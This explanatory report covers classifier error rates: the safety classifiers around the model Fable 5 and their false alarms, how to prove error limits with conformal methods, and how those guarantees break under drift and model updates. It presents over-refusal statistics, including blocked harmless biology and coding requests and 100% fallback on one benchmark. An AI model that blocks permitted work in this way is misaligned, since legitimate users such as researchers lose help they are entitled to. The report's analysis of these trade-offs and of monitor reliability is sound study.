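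Anthropic knowingly accepted many false alarms with Fable 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway, and says that this margin was much larger than at any earlier launch. In biology, the company blocked almost all requests at first. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that putting robustness and coverage first allowed an earlier release, and that precision could improve later.

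The cost rule supports a low threshold here. If helping with a weapon is a million times worse than giving a student a weaker answer, the threshold is about one in a million. Nobody can check whether a classifier is calibrated at that level, because by the rule of three the check would need about three million labelled requests without one harmful case. Blocking a whole topic avoids estimating such small probabilities.

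The rule adds up the harm from errors without regard to who suffers it. False alarms mostly affect biologists and security engineers, while misses affect the public. False alarms can also cost users money, because Anthropic now charges for certain blocked requests, including those the biology classifier stops before any answer appears. Anthropic does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and it says false positives are rarest in the categories it charges for.

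The published rates are not directly comparable because they measure different things. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) introduced the approach, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described a successor that uses less compute.

| System | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points | Additional refusals in production traffic |
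| Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 | 0.05% | Refusals in production traffic |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback |
| Fable 5, August 2026 | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks, compared with before the update |

The first two figures suggest a roughly eightfold improvement, if the traffic was similar. In the newer system, classifiers that need little compute screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. That design removes false alarms, but the second stage never receives the harmful exchanges that the first stage missed. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful exchanges that reach it, the two together catch about 90%.

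It would be a mistake to conclude that Fable 5's classifiers trigger a hundred times as often as those with the 0.05% rate. Suppose a classifier blocks 0.05% of requests, independently of each other. In a session with 100 requests, the chance of at least one block is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{100} \approx 4.9\%$$

So the same classifier could produce both figures. Real blocks are not independent, because a virologist may trigger several in an hour while a novelist may go a year without triggering any. Fable 5's classifiers also cover far more topics than the earlier ones, so they probably block a higher share of requests, but the published figures do not show how much higher.

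The fallback rate also depends on what is counted. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that after one block, later turns in a conversation can go straight to the weaker model, Opus. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 sessions, each with 20 requests, trigger a classifier on the first request and then stay on Opus. The fallback rate is 4% of sessions. The classifier blocked only 40 of the 20,000 requests (0.2%), but Opus answered 800 (4%). Refusals by the model itself are a separate category, which a "refusal rate" may or may not include.

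None of these is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a classifier blocks. That rate would also depend on which harmless requests are counted. If 2% of harmless requests concern biology and the classifier blocks 90% of those and no others, the rate is 1.8% overall but 90% for biology requests. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent testing, Fable 5 fell back on 100% of the tasks in ProgramBench, a coding benchmark. Someone whose work resembles those tasks can't use the average of under 5% of sessions to predict how often Fable 5 will fall back for them.

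Anthropic has changed the classifiers several times since launch. At the end of June, it added a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often. For biology, it rewrote the rules for what to block, with expert advice, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology still triggers a fallback. Anthropic's later notes on Fable 5.1 report fewer false positives in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, but the company kept a wide safety margin there too.

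An 85% reduction in biology fallbacks could come from a classifier that better distinguishes harmless from harmful requests, or from a higher cut-off. Suppose there were 1,000 fallbacks before the update, 20 of them for harmful requests, and 150 afterwards. The 150 could include all 20 harmful requests or none of them. To tell which happened, we need to know the miss rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the classifier lets through.

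Neither the launch post nor the June and August updates give an overall miss rate. The June update says that the new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts with one technique that outside researchers had reported, but that is weak evidence about other requests. The August update says that the retrained biology classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests. Anthropic and outside experts also tested the safeguards adversarially and had found no general way around them by the end of June, but such tests don't measure what share of harmful requests gets through.

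The miss rate on real traffic would be very hard to measure. If one request in 100,000 were harmful, a random sample would need about 30 million requests to contain 300 harmful ones, and reviewers would have to recognise them even when they were disguised. A fixed set of realistic harmful requests, written by experts and kept secret, would be more practical. Its miss rate would not exactly match the one on real traffic, but running the set before and after the August update would have shown whether the 85% reduction came with more misses.

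## What limit on errors can be proved, and how many cases stay undecided?

A developer can prove a limit on a classifier's errors even if its confidence scores are badly calibrated, because the proof uses the scores only to rank cases from most to least confident. People label a validation sample, and the developer counts the errors above each possible threshold and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. The limit still holds if the scores are poor, but the classifier must leave more cases undecided.

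### Finding a threshold that passes

Suppose a platform wants a selective risk of at most 10%, with 90% confidence. It draws 1,000 posts at random and people label them. The classifier then gives each post a label and a confidence score, and the developer proceeds as follows:

1. List the candidate thresholds from strict to lenient before looking at any errors.
2. At the strictest threshold, count the accepted posts (those with a score at or above it) and the errors among them.
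3. Compute an upper limit on the true selective risk that allows for chance.
4. If the limit is at most 10%, the threshold passes. Move to the next one and repeat.
5. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

A simple way to get the upper limit is Hoeffding's inequality. With $n$ accepted cases and an observed error rate $\hat r$, the true selective risk is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no higher than

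$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 500 accepted cases, 20 errors and 90% confidence, this gives $0.04 + \sqrt{2.996/1000} \approx 0.095$, or 9.5%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, a study from June 2026, uses this form. The 2 inside the logarithm makes the bound also cover overestimates of the risk. The platform doesn't need that, so it can replace the 2 with 1, which lowers the limit to 8.8%.

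Labels are either right or wrong, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution and the developer can do much better. The exact limit is the error rate $R$ at which 20 or fewer errors in 500 would have a chance of only 10%:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{20}\binom{500}{k}R^k(1-R)^{500-k} = 0.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad R \approx 5.4\%$$

Hoeffding's limit is looser because it must hold for any loss between 0 and 1, including losses that vary far more than rare errors do. At the same observed error rate, Hoeffding's limit would fall to 5.4% only with about 8,000 accepted cases. The table shows a full scan with both limits.

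| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error | Hoeffding limit | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| 0.90 | 500 | 20 | 4.0% | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| 0.80 | 650 | 39 | 6.0% | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| 0.70 | 800 | 64 | 8.0% | 12.3% | 9.4% |
| 0.60 | 900 | 90 | 10.0% | 14.1% | 11.4% |

With Hoeffding's limit, the scan fails at 0.80 and keeps 0.90, so the classifier decides half of the posts. With the exact limit and the same classifier and human labels, the scan keeps 0.70 and the classifier decides 80%. Hoeffding's limit is useful for partial errors, such as the share of a form's fields that a model fills in wrongly, but there is little reason to use it for right-or-wrong labels.

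The scan tests several thresholds, which would normally increase the chance that a bad one, with a true selective risk above 10%, passes by luck. Stopping at the first failure prevents this. The scan can't keep any bad threshold unless the first bad one it reaches passes, and a single test at 90% confidence passes that one at most 10% of the time. The chance of ending up with a bad threshold is therefore at most 10%, however long the list is and even if the risk doesn't rise steadily as the threshold falls.

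A developer who keeps testing after a failure and picks the most lenient threshold that passes loses this protection, because each bad threshold tested could pass by chance. The June study discloses that an earlier version of its own software made this mistake. The Bonferroni correction is a valid alternative that divides the permitted 10% among the thresholds. With 200 thresholds, each test needs 99.95% confidence, which raises the exact limit for 20 errors in 500 from 5.4% to about 7.7%.

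If the scan starts at a threshold that accepts only a few posts, it fails at once, even if every label is right. For a 10% limit at 90% confidence, the exact method needs at least 22 accepted posts and Hoeffding's needs 150. The developer can start at the strictest threshold that accepts enough posts, because this choice depends on the scores, not the errors. The model, prompt and scoring method all have to be final before the scan begins.

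### An average promise and a promise about one threshold

Two general methods give provable limits of this kind, with different guarantees. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) limits the expected loss on the next case. It requires a loss that never increases as the threshold becomes more cautious. The number of missed violations is one such loss, because flagging more posts cannot raise it.

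Suppose the validation sample contains 200 violations and the platform wants to miss at most 10%. If $m$ is the number missed at a given cut-off, the method chooses the highest cut-off for which

$$\frac{m+1}{200+1} \le 0.10$$

This allows 19 misses. The added 1 is for the next, unseen violation, which the rule counts as a miss. The rule works because, under exchangeability, that violation's score is equally likely to take any rank among all 201 scores. The classifier misses it only if its score is among the 20 lowest, which has probability $20/201$, just under 10%.

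This 10% is an average over all the validation samples the platform might have drawn, not the miss rate of the particular cut-off it ends up using. If the scores have no ties, nearly half of all possible samples lead to a cut-off with a true miss rate above 10%, and one in ten leads to a miss rate above 12.7%. Results also varied in Angelopoulos and colleagues' own experiments, which set a 10% limit on the share of each gut polyp that an image model missed. The average over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits exceeded the target.

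*Learn then Test* (2021), by several of the same researchers, makes a promise about the chosen threshold itself. It starts from the hypothesis that a threshold's true risk is above $\alpha$ and looks for evidence against it. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) writes out the procedure with a p-value from Hoeffding's inequality:

$$p = e^{-2n(\alpha-\hat r)^2} \quad \text{for } \hat r < \alpha$$

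For 20 errors in 500 and a target of 10%, $p = e^{-3.6} \approx 0.027$, which is strong enough evidence at 90% confidence. The method then corrects for testing many thresholds, for example with the scan that stops at the first failure. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every threshold it returns has a true risk of at most $\alpha$. With the exact limit, this stronger guarantee allows 14 misses among the 200 violations instead of 19, so the platform has to flag more posts.

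| | Conformal risk control | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|
| What stays below the target | Expected loss on the next case, averaged over validation samples | True risk of the threshold in use |
| Chance of failure | Not stated for a single threshold | At most $\delta$ |
| Permitted losses | Only those that never rise as the threshold gets more cautious | Any loss within known bounds |
| Assumption about the data | Exchangeable cases | Independent cases from one distribution |

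A platform usually sets a threshold once and keeps it for months, so the second guarantee is generally more useful. A method's name doesn't reliably indicate which guarantee it provides. The June study calls its method conformal risk control, but it uses the scan and proves a guarantee of the second kind.

Selective risk does not meet the condition in the first column, because a more lenient threshold may accept more correct labels and lower the error rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their method can fail by almost any amount on such losses. *Risk Control*, the guide to MAPIE, a software library for these methods, therefore lists Learn then Test as the option for risks that can either rise or fall as the threshold loosens.

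Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the average promise to selective risk by adding a correction for instability. If removing one validation case shifts the threshold by at most $K$ places in the ranking, the selective risk is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{1}{\text{coverage}}\cdot\frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

With 999 validation cases, a target of 10%, an average $K$ of 5 and a coverage of 50%, the limit is 11.8%. Angelopoulos's own formula does not divide by coverage and would give 10.9%. The division follows directly from the definition of selective risk, and *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) includes it.

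Wang and colleagues also constructed a case in which an earlier rule, which accepts as many cases as the validation sample seems to allow, exceeds the target error rate even on average. Their replacement starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe and then accepts more cases, but the gain can be small. If the safe threshold accepts half of all cases, 6% of those are wrong and the target is 10%, their more generous formula lets the threshold move past at most 20 more cases in a validation sample of 1,000.

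### Model judges that may decline to answer

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applied the scan to model judges, which compare two answers to a request and choose the one people would prefer. Each comparison goes first to a small model, Mistral-7B. If its confidence is below its threshold, the comparison goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. If none of them is confident enough, the comparison stays undecided. Jung and colleagues set the thresholds with 500 comparisons labelled by people, using the exact binomial limit at 90% confidence, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. The targets were 90% agreement with people on summaries and 85% on chatbot answers.

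| Method | Coverage, summaries | Splits that met the target | Coverage, chatbot answers | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, taking its confidence at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, most lenient threshold that looked safe | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three models with the scan | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

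The scan met the target in about 91% of splits, as a method with 90% confidence should. Choosing the most lenient threshold that looked safe, without allowing for chance, missed the target about half the time. The two methods had nearly the same coverage, so the guarantee reduced coverage only slightly here, although the comparison is not exact because the scan used three models and the other method used one.

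Jung and colleagues also improved the confidence score. They showed the model examples of one annotator's past choices, repeated this for up to five real or simulated annotators, and averaged the resulting probabilities. On summaries, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from 0.196 to 0.039. The guarantee would hold without this step, but the judges would decide fewer cases. Weaker judges also decide fewer cases. With a target of 80% on chatbot answers, a version without GPT-4 still met the target in 91% of splits, but it decided 68.3% of cases instead of 77.6%.

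The undecided comparisons were also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions on each chatbot comparison, and on average 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on the undecided ones, compared with 90.2% on the rest. Sending an undecided case to one person may therefore not settle it, because other people may disagree with that person's label. The guarantee concerns agreement with people, so it does not protect against preferences that people and models share, such as favoring longer answers.

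### The smallest share that must stay undecided

Better statistics can raise coverage only up to a point. Let $\mu$ be the base error rate, meaning the share of errors if the classifier decided every case, and let $c$ be its coverage. If the selective risk is at most $\alpha$, the decided cases contain errors amounting to at most $\alpha c$ of all cases. The undecided ones contain at most $1-c$, even if the classifier would have been wrong on every one of them. Therefore

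$$\mu \le \alpha c + (1-c) \quad\Rightarrow\quad 1-c \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If the base error rate is 24% and the target is 10%, at least $0.14/0.90 = 15.6\%$ of cases must stay undecided. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* gives these figures for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, picking out names in news text. Of 1,000 cases, 240 are wrong. If 156 of those stay undecided, 84 errors remain in 844 decisions, which is just under 10%.

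A classifier can reach this floor only if its score ranks those 156 errors below every case it decides. In the platform's scan, suppose the classifier would make 130 errors if it decided all 1,000 posts. The floor is then 3.3%, but the exact limit left 20% of posts undecided and Hoeffding's left 50%. If the score carried no information, every threshold would have a true error rate of about 13%, above the 10% target.

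The gap between the floor and the share actually left undecided was also large for the chatbot comparisons. GPT-4 disagreed with people on about 21.5% of them when it decided every case, so a target of 15% disagreement would require it to leave at least 7.6% undecided. Jung and colleagues' three-model system left 36.8% undecided. The floor is mainly useful as a quick check before designing a workflow. For example, a team that can review only 10% of cases by hand can rule out a target whose floor is 30%.

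### Why so few combinations passed

The June study tried to certify, at 90% confidence, 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets from 5% to 20%. The six models were four sizes of Qwen2.5 (3, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. The tasks were picking out names, answering factual questions, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting data into a structured format.

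| Limit | Combinations certified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 | 7.1% |
| Bernstein | 72 | 10.1% |
| Betting test | 80 | 11.2% |

Bernstein's limit accounts for how much the errors vary. For 20 errors in 500 it gives about 7.5%, between Hoeffding's 9.5% and the exact 5.4%. The betting test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the error rate is below the target, setting each bet before the next case is revealed. If the true error rate is at or above the target, the stake has at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold, so tenfold growth is good evidence that the threshold is safe.

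Nearly all the successes came from easy tasks. The betting test certified 72 of the 88 combinations whose errors varied little, but only 8 of the other 628. Data extraction had an average base error of 3.3% and passed without leaving any cases undecided. Multiple-choice questions in science and technology had a base error of 51.6%, so meeting a 10% target would have required leaving at least 46.2% of them undecided. Even with a target of 40%, the best limit certified 19% of the multiple-choice combinations. On the main split of the data, no certified threshold had an error rate above its target on the test cases.

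The success rate of about one in ten reflects the models and method tested, so it is not a general limit on how often guarantees are possible. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a model with a lower base error would pass more often. The method also made it impossible for some combinations to pass. Hoeffding's limit needs 600 error-free cases to certify a 5% target, but each multiple-choice dataset supplied only about 240 validation cases. Each scan also began at the strictest threshold that accepted at least 20 cases. For a 10% target, the betting test needs 49 error-free cases, Bernstein's limit 71 and Hoeffding's 150, so a scan that began with 30 cases failed under all three, no matter how accurate the model was. The exact binomial limit needs only 22 and would have suited the tasks with right-or-wrong answers.

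### Guarantees that promise nothing

A system can satisfy some guarantees without being useful. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, published in August 2026, examines a language model that labels network attacks by technique, such as password guessing or port scanning. Its conformal guarantee limits the share of all alerts that the system labels wrongly without a person. This share is a product:

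$$\text{wrong automated decisions} = \text{coverage} \times \text{selective risk}$$

A system that leaves every alert to an analyst therefore meets any limit, and one that decides 5% of alerts and gets them all wrong meets a limit of 5%. The work began when a conventional classifier met its target by deciding nothing. That was a quirk of one training run and did not recur, but the guarantee would have allowed it in every run.

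Merging labels can hide errors in a similar way. Suppose a platform has separate labels for insults and threats, and its classifier calls every threat an insult. If the platform reports both as "abuse", these errors disappear from the figures. The paper gives an identity for where a classifier's errors go:

$$\text{base error} = \text{wrong decisions} + \text{errors left to people} + \text{errors hidden by merging}$$

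For example, a classifier might be wrong on 200 of 1,000 alerts. If 90 of those alerts were left to analysts and merged labels hid another 60 errors, only 50 would be counted as wrong decisions. The reported rate of wrong decisions would be 5%, but the rate on the original labels would be 11%. Even a perfect score on merged labels doesn't limit how many errors there are on the original ones. Merging is reasonable when both labels lead to the same action, but it is misleading if a threat should go to the police and an insult should not.

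To rule out systems that do nothing, the paper pairs the limit on wrong decisions, $\alpha$, with a minimum coverage, $\rho$. Together they imply

$$\text{correct automated decisions} \ge \rho-\alpha, \qquad \text{selective risk} \le \frac{\alpha}{\rho}$$

If coverage is at least 80% and the system decides at most 5% of all alerts wrongly, it must decide at least 75% of all alerts correctly, and at most 6.25% of its decisions can be wrong. If the minimum coverage were only 10%, the same 5% limit would allow half of its decisions to be wrong.

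The coverage requirement is easy to check because it needs no human labels. If the system decides 840 of 1,000 randomly drawn alerts, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality shows with 90% confidence that its coverage is at least 80.6%. The limit on wrong decisions is weaker because it holds on average over validation samples, while the coverage limit applies to the threshold in use. To state a single confidence level for both, we would need a high-confidence limit on errors as well.

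The rule for abstaining can cap coverage. This system decides an alert only if exactly one attack technique has a probability above the cut-off. An alert whose top two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.40 is decided at any cut-off between them, but one with 0.48 and 0.47 is decided only if the cut-off falls in that much narrower gap. A developer can therefore find the highest possible coverage by trying every cut-off on unlabelled alerts. If that maximum is below 80%, labelling more validation cases will not raise coverage to 80%. If it is above 80%, the developer still needs labels to check whether the cut-offs with high coverage produce too many errors.

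In tests with six open models and three attack datasets, 65 of 72 combinations of model, dataset and target stayed within the limit on all five random splits. With a 5% target, the systems decided an average of 83.4% of alerts correctly. But the tests included only real attacks, sorted into at most three types per dataset. They provide no evidence about errors on harmless traffic that looks suspicious, which security teams also have to deal with.

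### When the average hides a group

A limit on the average error rate can hold even when one group has far more errors than the rest, as in the earlier example of messages in two languages. If that group's share of cases grows, the average can exceed the limit. Suppose a classifier accepts equal numbers of easy, medium and hard cases, with error rates of 2%, 8% and 20%, for an average of 10%. If hard cases grow to half of the total and easy ones shrink to 17%, the average rises to about 13%, even though the error rate for each kind of case is unchanged.

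Salem, Pontes and colleagues tested this on 1,172 school science questions in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (July 2026). They set one threshold to limit the error rate to 10%, using a validation sample with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. In the test sample, half of the questions were hard, a third were medium and the rest were easy. Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of repeated trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 32% and Gemma 3 4B in 15%. The introduction describes the 47% as violations of the limit for groups, but the results measure the overall error rate. The error rate on hard questions alone may well have exceeded 10% more often.

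The 47% probably overstates the effect of the changed mix. Salem and colleagues defined a hard question as one on which the model had low confidence, and they used the same confidence for the threshold. When another model's confidence determined the difficulty, the rate for Qwen fell to 31%, while the rates for Llama and Gemma rose to 36% and 39%. Even without any change in the mix, the method exceeded its limit in 9% to 11% of trials, above the intended maximum of 5%. Random variation in the test samples explains some of the excess. The method also kept the most lenient threshold that passed, without stopping at the first failure, so the proof for the scan does not cover it.

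Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions worked much better. When difficulty was based on another model's confidence, the overall error rate exceeded 10% in 2% of trials for Qwen and Llama and in 7% for Gemma. If every group meets the limit, any mix of them does too, as long as the error rate within each group stays the same.

The drawback is that each group needs its own labelled cases. Testing more groups also makes it more likely that at least one passes by chance when it should fail, so a joint guarantee needs higher confidence for each group. Salem and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among the groups. The table applies this correction to a 10% limit, using the exact binomial method.

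| Groups | Confidence for each group | Accepted cases per group, no errors | Accepted cases per group, 5% errors | Total with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 29 | about 120 | about 120 |
| 5 | 99% | 44 | about 200 | about 1,000 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 66 | about 320 | about 16,000 |

The number of cases needed per group grows only slowly as the confidence level rises. Most of the work comes from needing a sample for every group. These numbers count only the cases that the classifier accepts, so at 50% coverage people have to label twice as many. If a group makes up 1% of the traffic, a random sample with 200 accepted cases from that group would need at least 20,000 posts. The platform can save a lot of work by sampling each group separately, if it can tell each post's group.

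Group limits also reduce coverage. Salem and colleagues' full method sets limits for individual groups and for the whole population, and tries the most specific one first. On the science questions, coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen, from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama and from 29.4% to 8.4% for Gemma. For Qwen, people would have to handle 37 more cases in every hundred, although the paper calls the loss of coverage "modest". The Bonferroni correction accounts for about 11 of those 37. Qwen's remaining error rate was only 1.8%, far below the permitted 10%, which suggests that a less cautious method could recover some of the lost coverage.

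Mistakes in the reference labels can sharply reduce coverage, the share of cases the system decides. When Salem and colleagues changed 5% of the validation labels, Qwen's coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6%. With 10% changed, it fell to 8.5%. Random label mistakes like these look like extra classifier errors, so they make the thresholds stricter and the error limit still holds. But mistakes that people and the classifier share make the thresholds too lenient.

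Salem and colleagues set no separate limit for groups with fewer than 30 validation cases and instead use the threshold of the larger group that contains them. If a platform did this for a rarely used language, it would decide posts in that language using an average that mostly describes posts in other languages. Until the platform has enough labelled posts in the rarer language, it is safer for people to decide those cases.

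## When does a guarantee stop holding?

A proved limit on errors applies to the system as it was when people labelled the validation sample. It covers later cases only if they are exchangeable with that sample. This assumption can fail in a running system if the inputs shift, the provider replaces the model, the organisation rewrites its policy, or people change what they submit because of the classifier's decisions. Each of these changes leaves a different part of the old evidence usable.

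### New inputs

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* tested whether thresholds set on one dataset to keep selective risk below 10% would still do so on another. In one task, models picked out names in text, which changed from newswire to social media or Wikipedia. In the other, they answered questions, first from trivia quizzes and then from Google searches. Neither task is classification, but the thresholds work the same way. Selective risk exceeded 10% in 14 of the 16 moves between datasets, and in the other two the system abstained on almost every item.

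No threshold could have met the target without leaving many cases undecided. The models were wrong on 40% to 84% of cases in the new data. By the formula in the previous section, at least a third of cases had to stay undecided on the easiest move to new data, and at least 82% on the hardest.

Adaptive thresholds, which move as the system learns whether its decisions were right, also missed the target on 14 of 16 moves, with every step size tested. This is weaker evidence against them than it looks. The study prints the rule as

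$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{t-1} + \gamma(\alpha - e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is the error on case $t$ (zero if the system left it undecided), $\alpha$ is the target and $\gamma$ is the step size. The system decides a case when its score is at least $\lambda$, so an error ought to raise $\lambda$, but the printed rule lowers it. The results fit that reading. In eight of the 16 runs, the system decided at least 90% of cases and got 43% to 73% of them wrong. Even with the sign corrected, the rule would only limit wrong decisions as a share of all cases, which is a weak promise when the system decides few of them.

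When the data changed more gradually, as with news articles sorted by date, the study reports that adaptive thresholds cut missed targets from 15 in 25 to 1 in 25. Those figures come from an earlier run, which may have used a different version of the rule.

The study also tried a monitor that receives the correct answer to every case, including the undecided ones. It never exceeded the limit on the 16 moves, because it certified no threshold and left every case undecided. Where the target was achievable, it decided 65% of cases in one test and 97% in another, which had a target of 40%. In practice, however, a team has correct answers for only a random sample of cases, since it would hardly need a classifier if it had them all.

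### New versions of the model

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's fall came mostly from a new bias toward answering "composite". The June version gave that answer for 98.7% of the numbers (the paper gives the sum of its two percentages as 99.7%), and because half the numbers were prime, its accuracy was close to 50%. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four.

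Recent updates have had effects just as large. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, and rate them from 1 to 4. With the same prompt, the share of papers rated 3 or 4 fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, released about seven months apart, on 183 randomly drawn papers. It fell by 53 points between Gemini 3.8 Flash and a Gemini 4 model on 60 papers. No paper moved up. On a sample of up to 24 papers, running the same version twice changed the verdict on at most five. Human reviewers of that sample gave a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews, compared with 82% for Opus 4.6 and 12% for Opus 5.5, so neither version had a usable cut-off for acceptance.

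The two Opus versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on 57 papers, so a new cut-off could fix much of the problem. A new cut-off could not have restored the original selection in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), where a pipeline selected the best 30% of a set of proposals and a minor upgrade from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59% of the selection. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so no cut-off could separate them.

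Smaller shifts can also mislead. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested five version changes on student essays. All five shifted the average score, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that switched versions between two years could have recorded a large decline in writing quality when there was none. Upgrades also don't reliably improve the labels. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found no robust gain between successive releases of MiniMax's models.

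Providers retire hosted model versions, so an organisation can't keep using one forever. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) reports that three providers retired 22 versions, with a median lifespan of about 16 months. It also compares Llama 3.3 70B with GPT-OSS 120B, a replacement recommended by the hosting company, Groq. The decision changed on 19 of 50 cases, 18 of them from approval to refusal. The two models ran with different limits on answer length and reasoning, so the change of model may not explain all 19 changes.

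Providers make some changes without notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 commercial model services and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. Over about four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with published weights and none among OpenAI's 19 services. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it doesn't show whether any labels changed. But at GPT-4.1's prices it costs 14 cents a year per service, so it is worth using where a service returns token probabilities. For services that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes monitoring inputs for which two outputs are almost equally likely.

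### Different labels for the same input

Many developers set a model's temperature to zero and expect identical answers. Temperature, $T$, controls how a program turns the model's score $z_i$ for each token into a probability:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

As $T$ approaches zero, the token with the highest score gets all the probability. At temperature zero, the program picks that token, which removes the deliberate randomness. But the scores can still vary, because computers round their results at each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. Successive requests may also go to different hardware, as Chauvin and colleagues note. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of two tokens with probabilities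 of 0.499 and 0.500, where a tiny change in the scores is enough to change the answer.

Borderline cases are therefore most at risk. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation matters for token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and is negligible near 0 and 1. Ku and Siddiqui tested two pairs of models, running each model three times at temperature zero on 50 cases. In each pair, the decision varied in 2 of the 100 combinations of model and case, and the wording of the reasons varied in 40 for one pair and 24 for the other. These rates may not apply elsewhere, since *Stochastic CHAOS* cites older experiments in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between runs.

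Engineers can eliminate the variation with software that performs the additions in the same order whatever the batch size, though this takes more computation. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) lists two newer methods, LLM-42 and CoRun, but argues that a process only needs its relevant result to be stable, which for a classifier is the label. Storing each label and reusing it when the same input comes back is a simple way to achieve this. Sunkavalli found that averaging several runs also makes scores more stable, but not more accurate.

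Random variation in labels between runs does not in itself invalidate a guarantee. If labels varied in the same way on the validation sample, the measured error rate already includes the effect. The variation is still a fairness problem, because someone whose application was refused can reasonably object that it might have been accepted on a second run.

### A rewritten policy

Suppose a platform decides that slurs reclaimed by the group they once targeted no longer break its rules. The posts and the model have not changed, but some reference labels are now wrong. In the previous section's example, the classifier made 20 errors on 500 accepted posts, which gave an exact limit of 5.4%. If the new policy reverses the correct label on 30 of the posts the classifier got right, and the classifier still follows the old policy, its errors rise to 50 and the limit rises to about 12%.

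A test against the old labels would still show 20 errors. If engineers then put the new policy in the prompt and the classifier applies it correctly to those 30 posts, the same test would show 50 errors, although the classifier has improved. People have to relabel the affected cases before anyone can judge the new prompt.

According to *PromptOps* (2026), an unchanged model can stop agreeing with the people it was validated against when policies, user behaviour or the mix of cases change. In the paper's experiments, repeatedly adjusting the prompt could restore performance, but the best method and timing differed between the two models tested.

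### People who respond to the classifier

Once a classifier's labels lead to removed posts or refused applications, people have a reason to change what they submit, which need not be dishonest. Future submissions then depend partly on the classifier's mistakes, while the validation sample came from people who were not responding to the classifier.

For example, suppose the classifier misses 90% of one kind of violation and 3.3% of the rest, and the first kind makes up 2% of all violations. A random sample correctly puts the overall miss rate at about 5%. If the first kind grows to half of all violations because posts of that kind tend to stay up, the miss rate rises to 47%. A larger sample of past posts would only have made the 5% estimate more precise. Separate limits for each group help only if someone identified the right group in advance.

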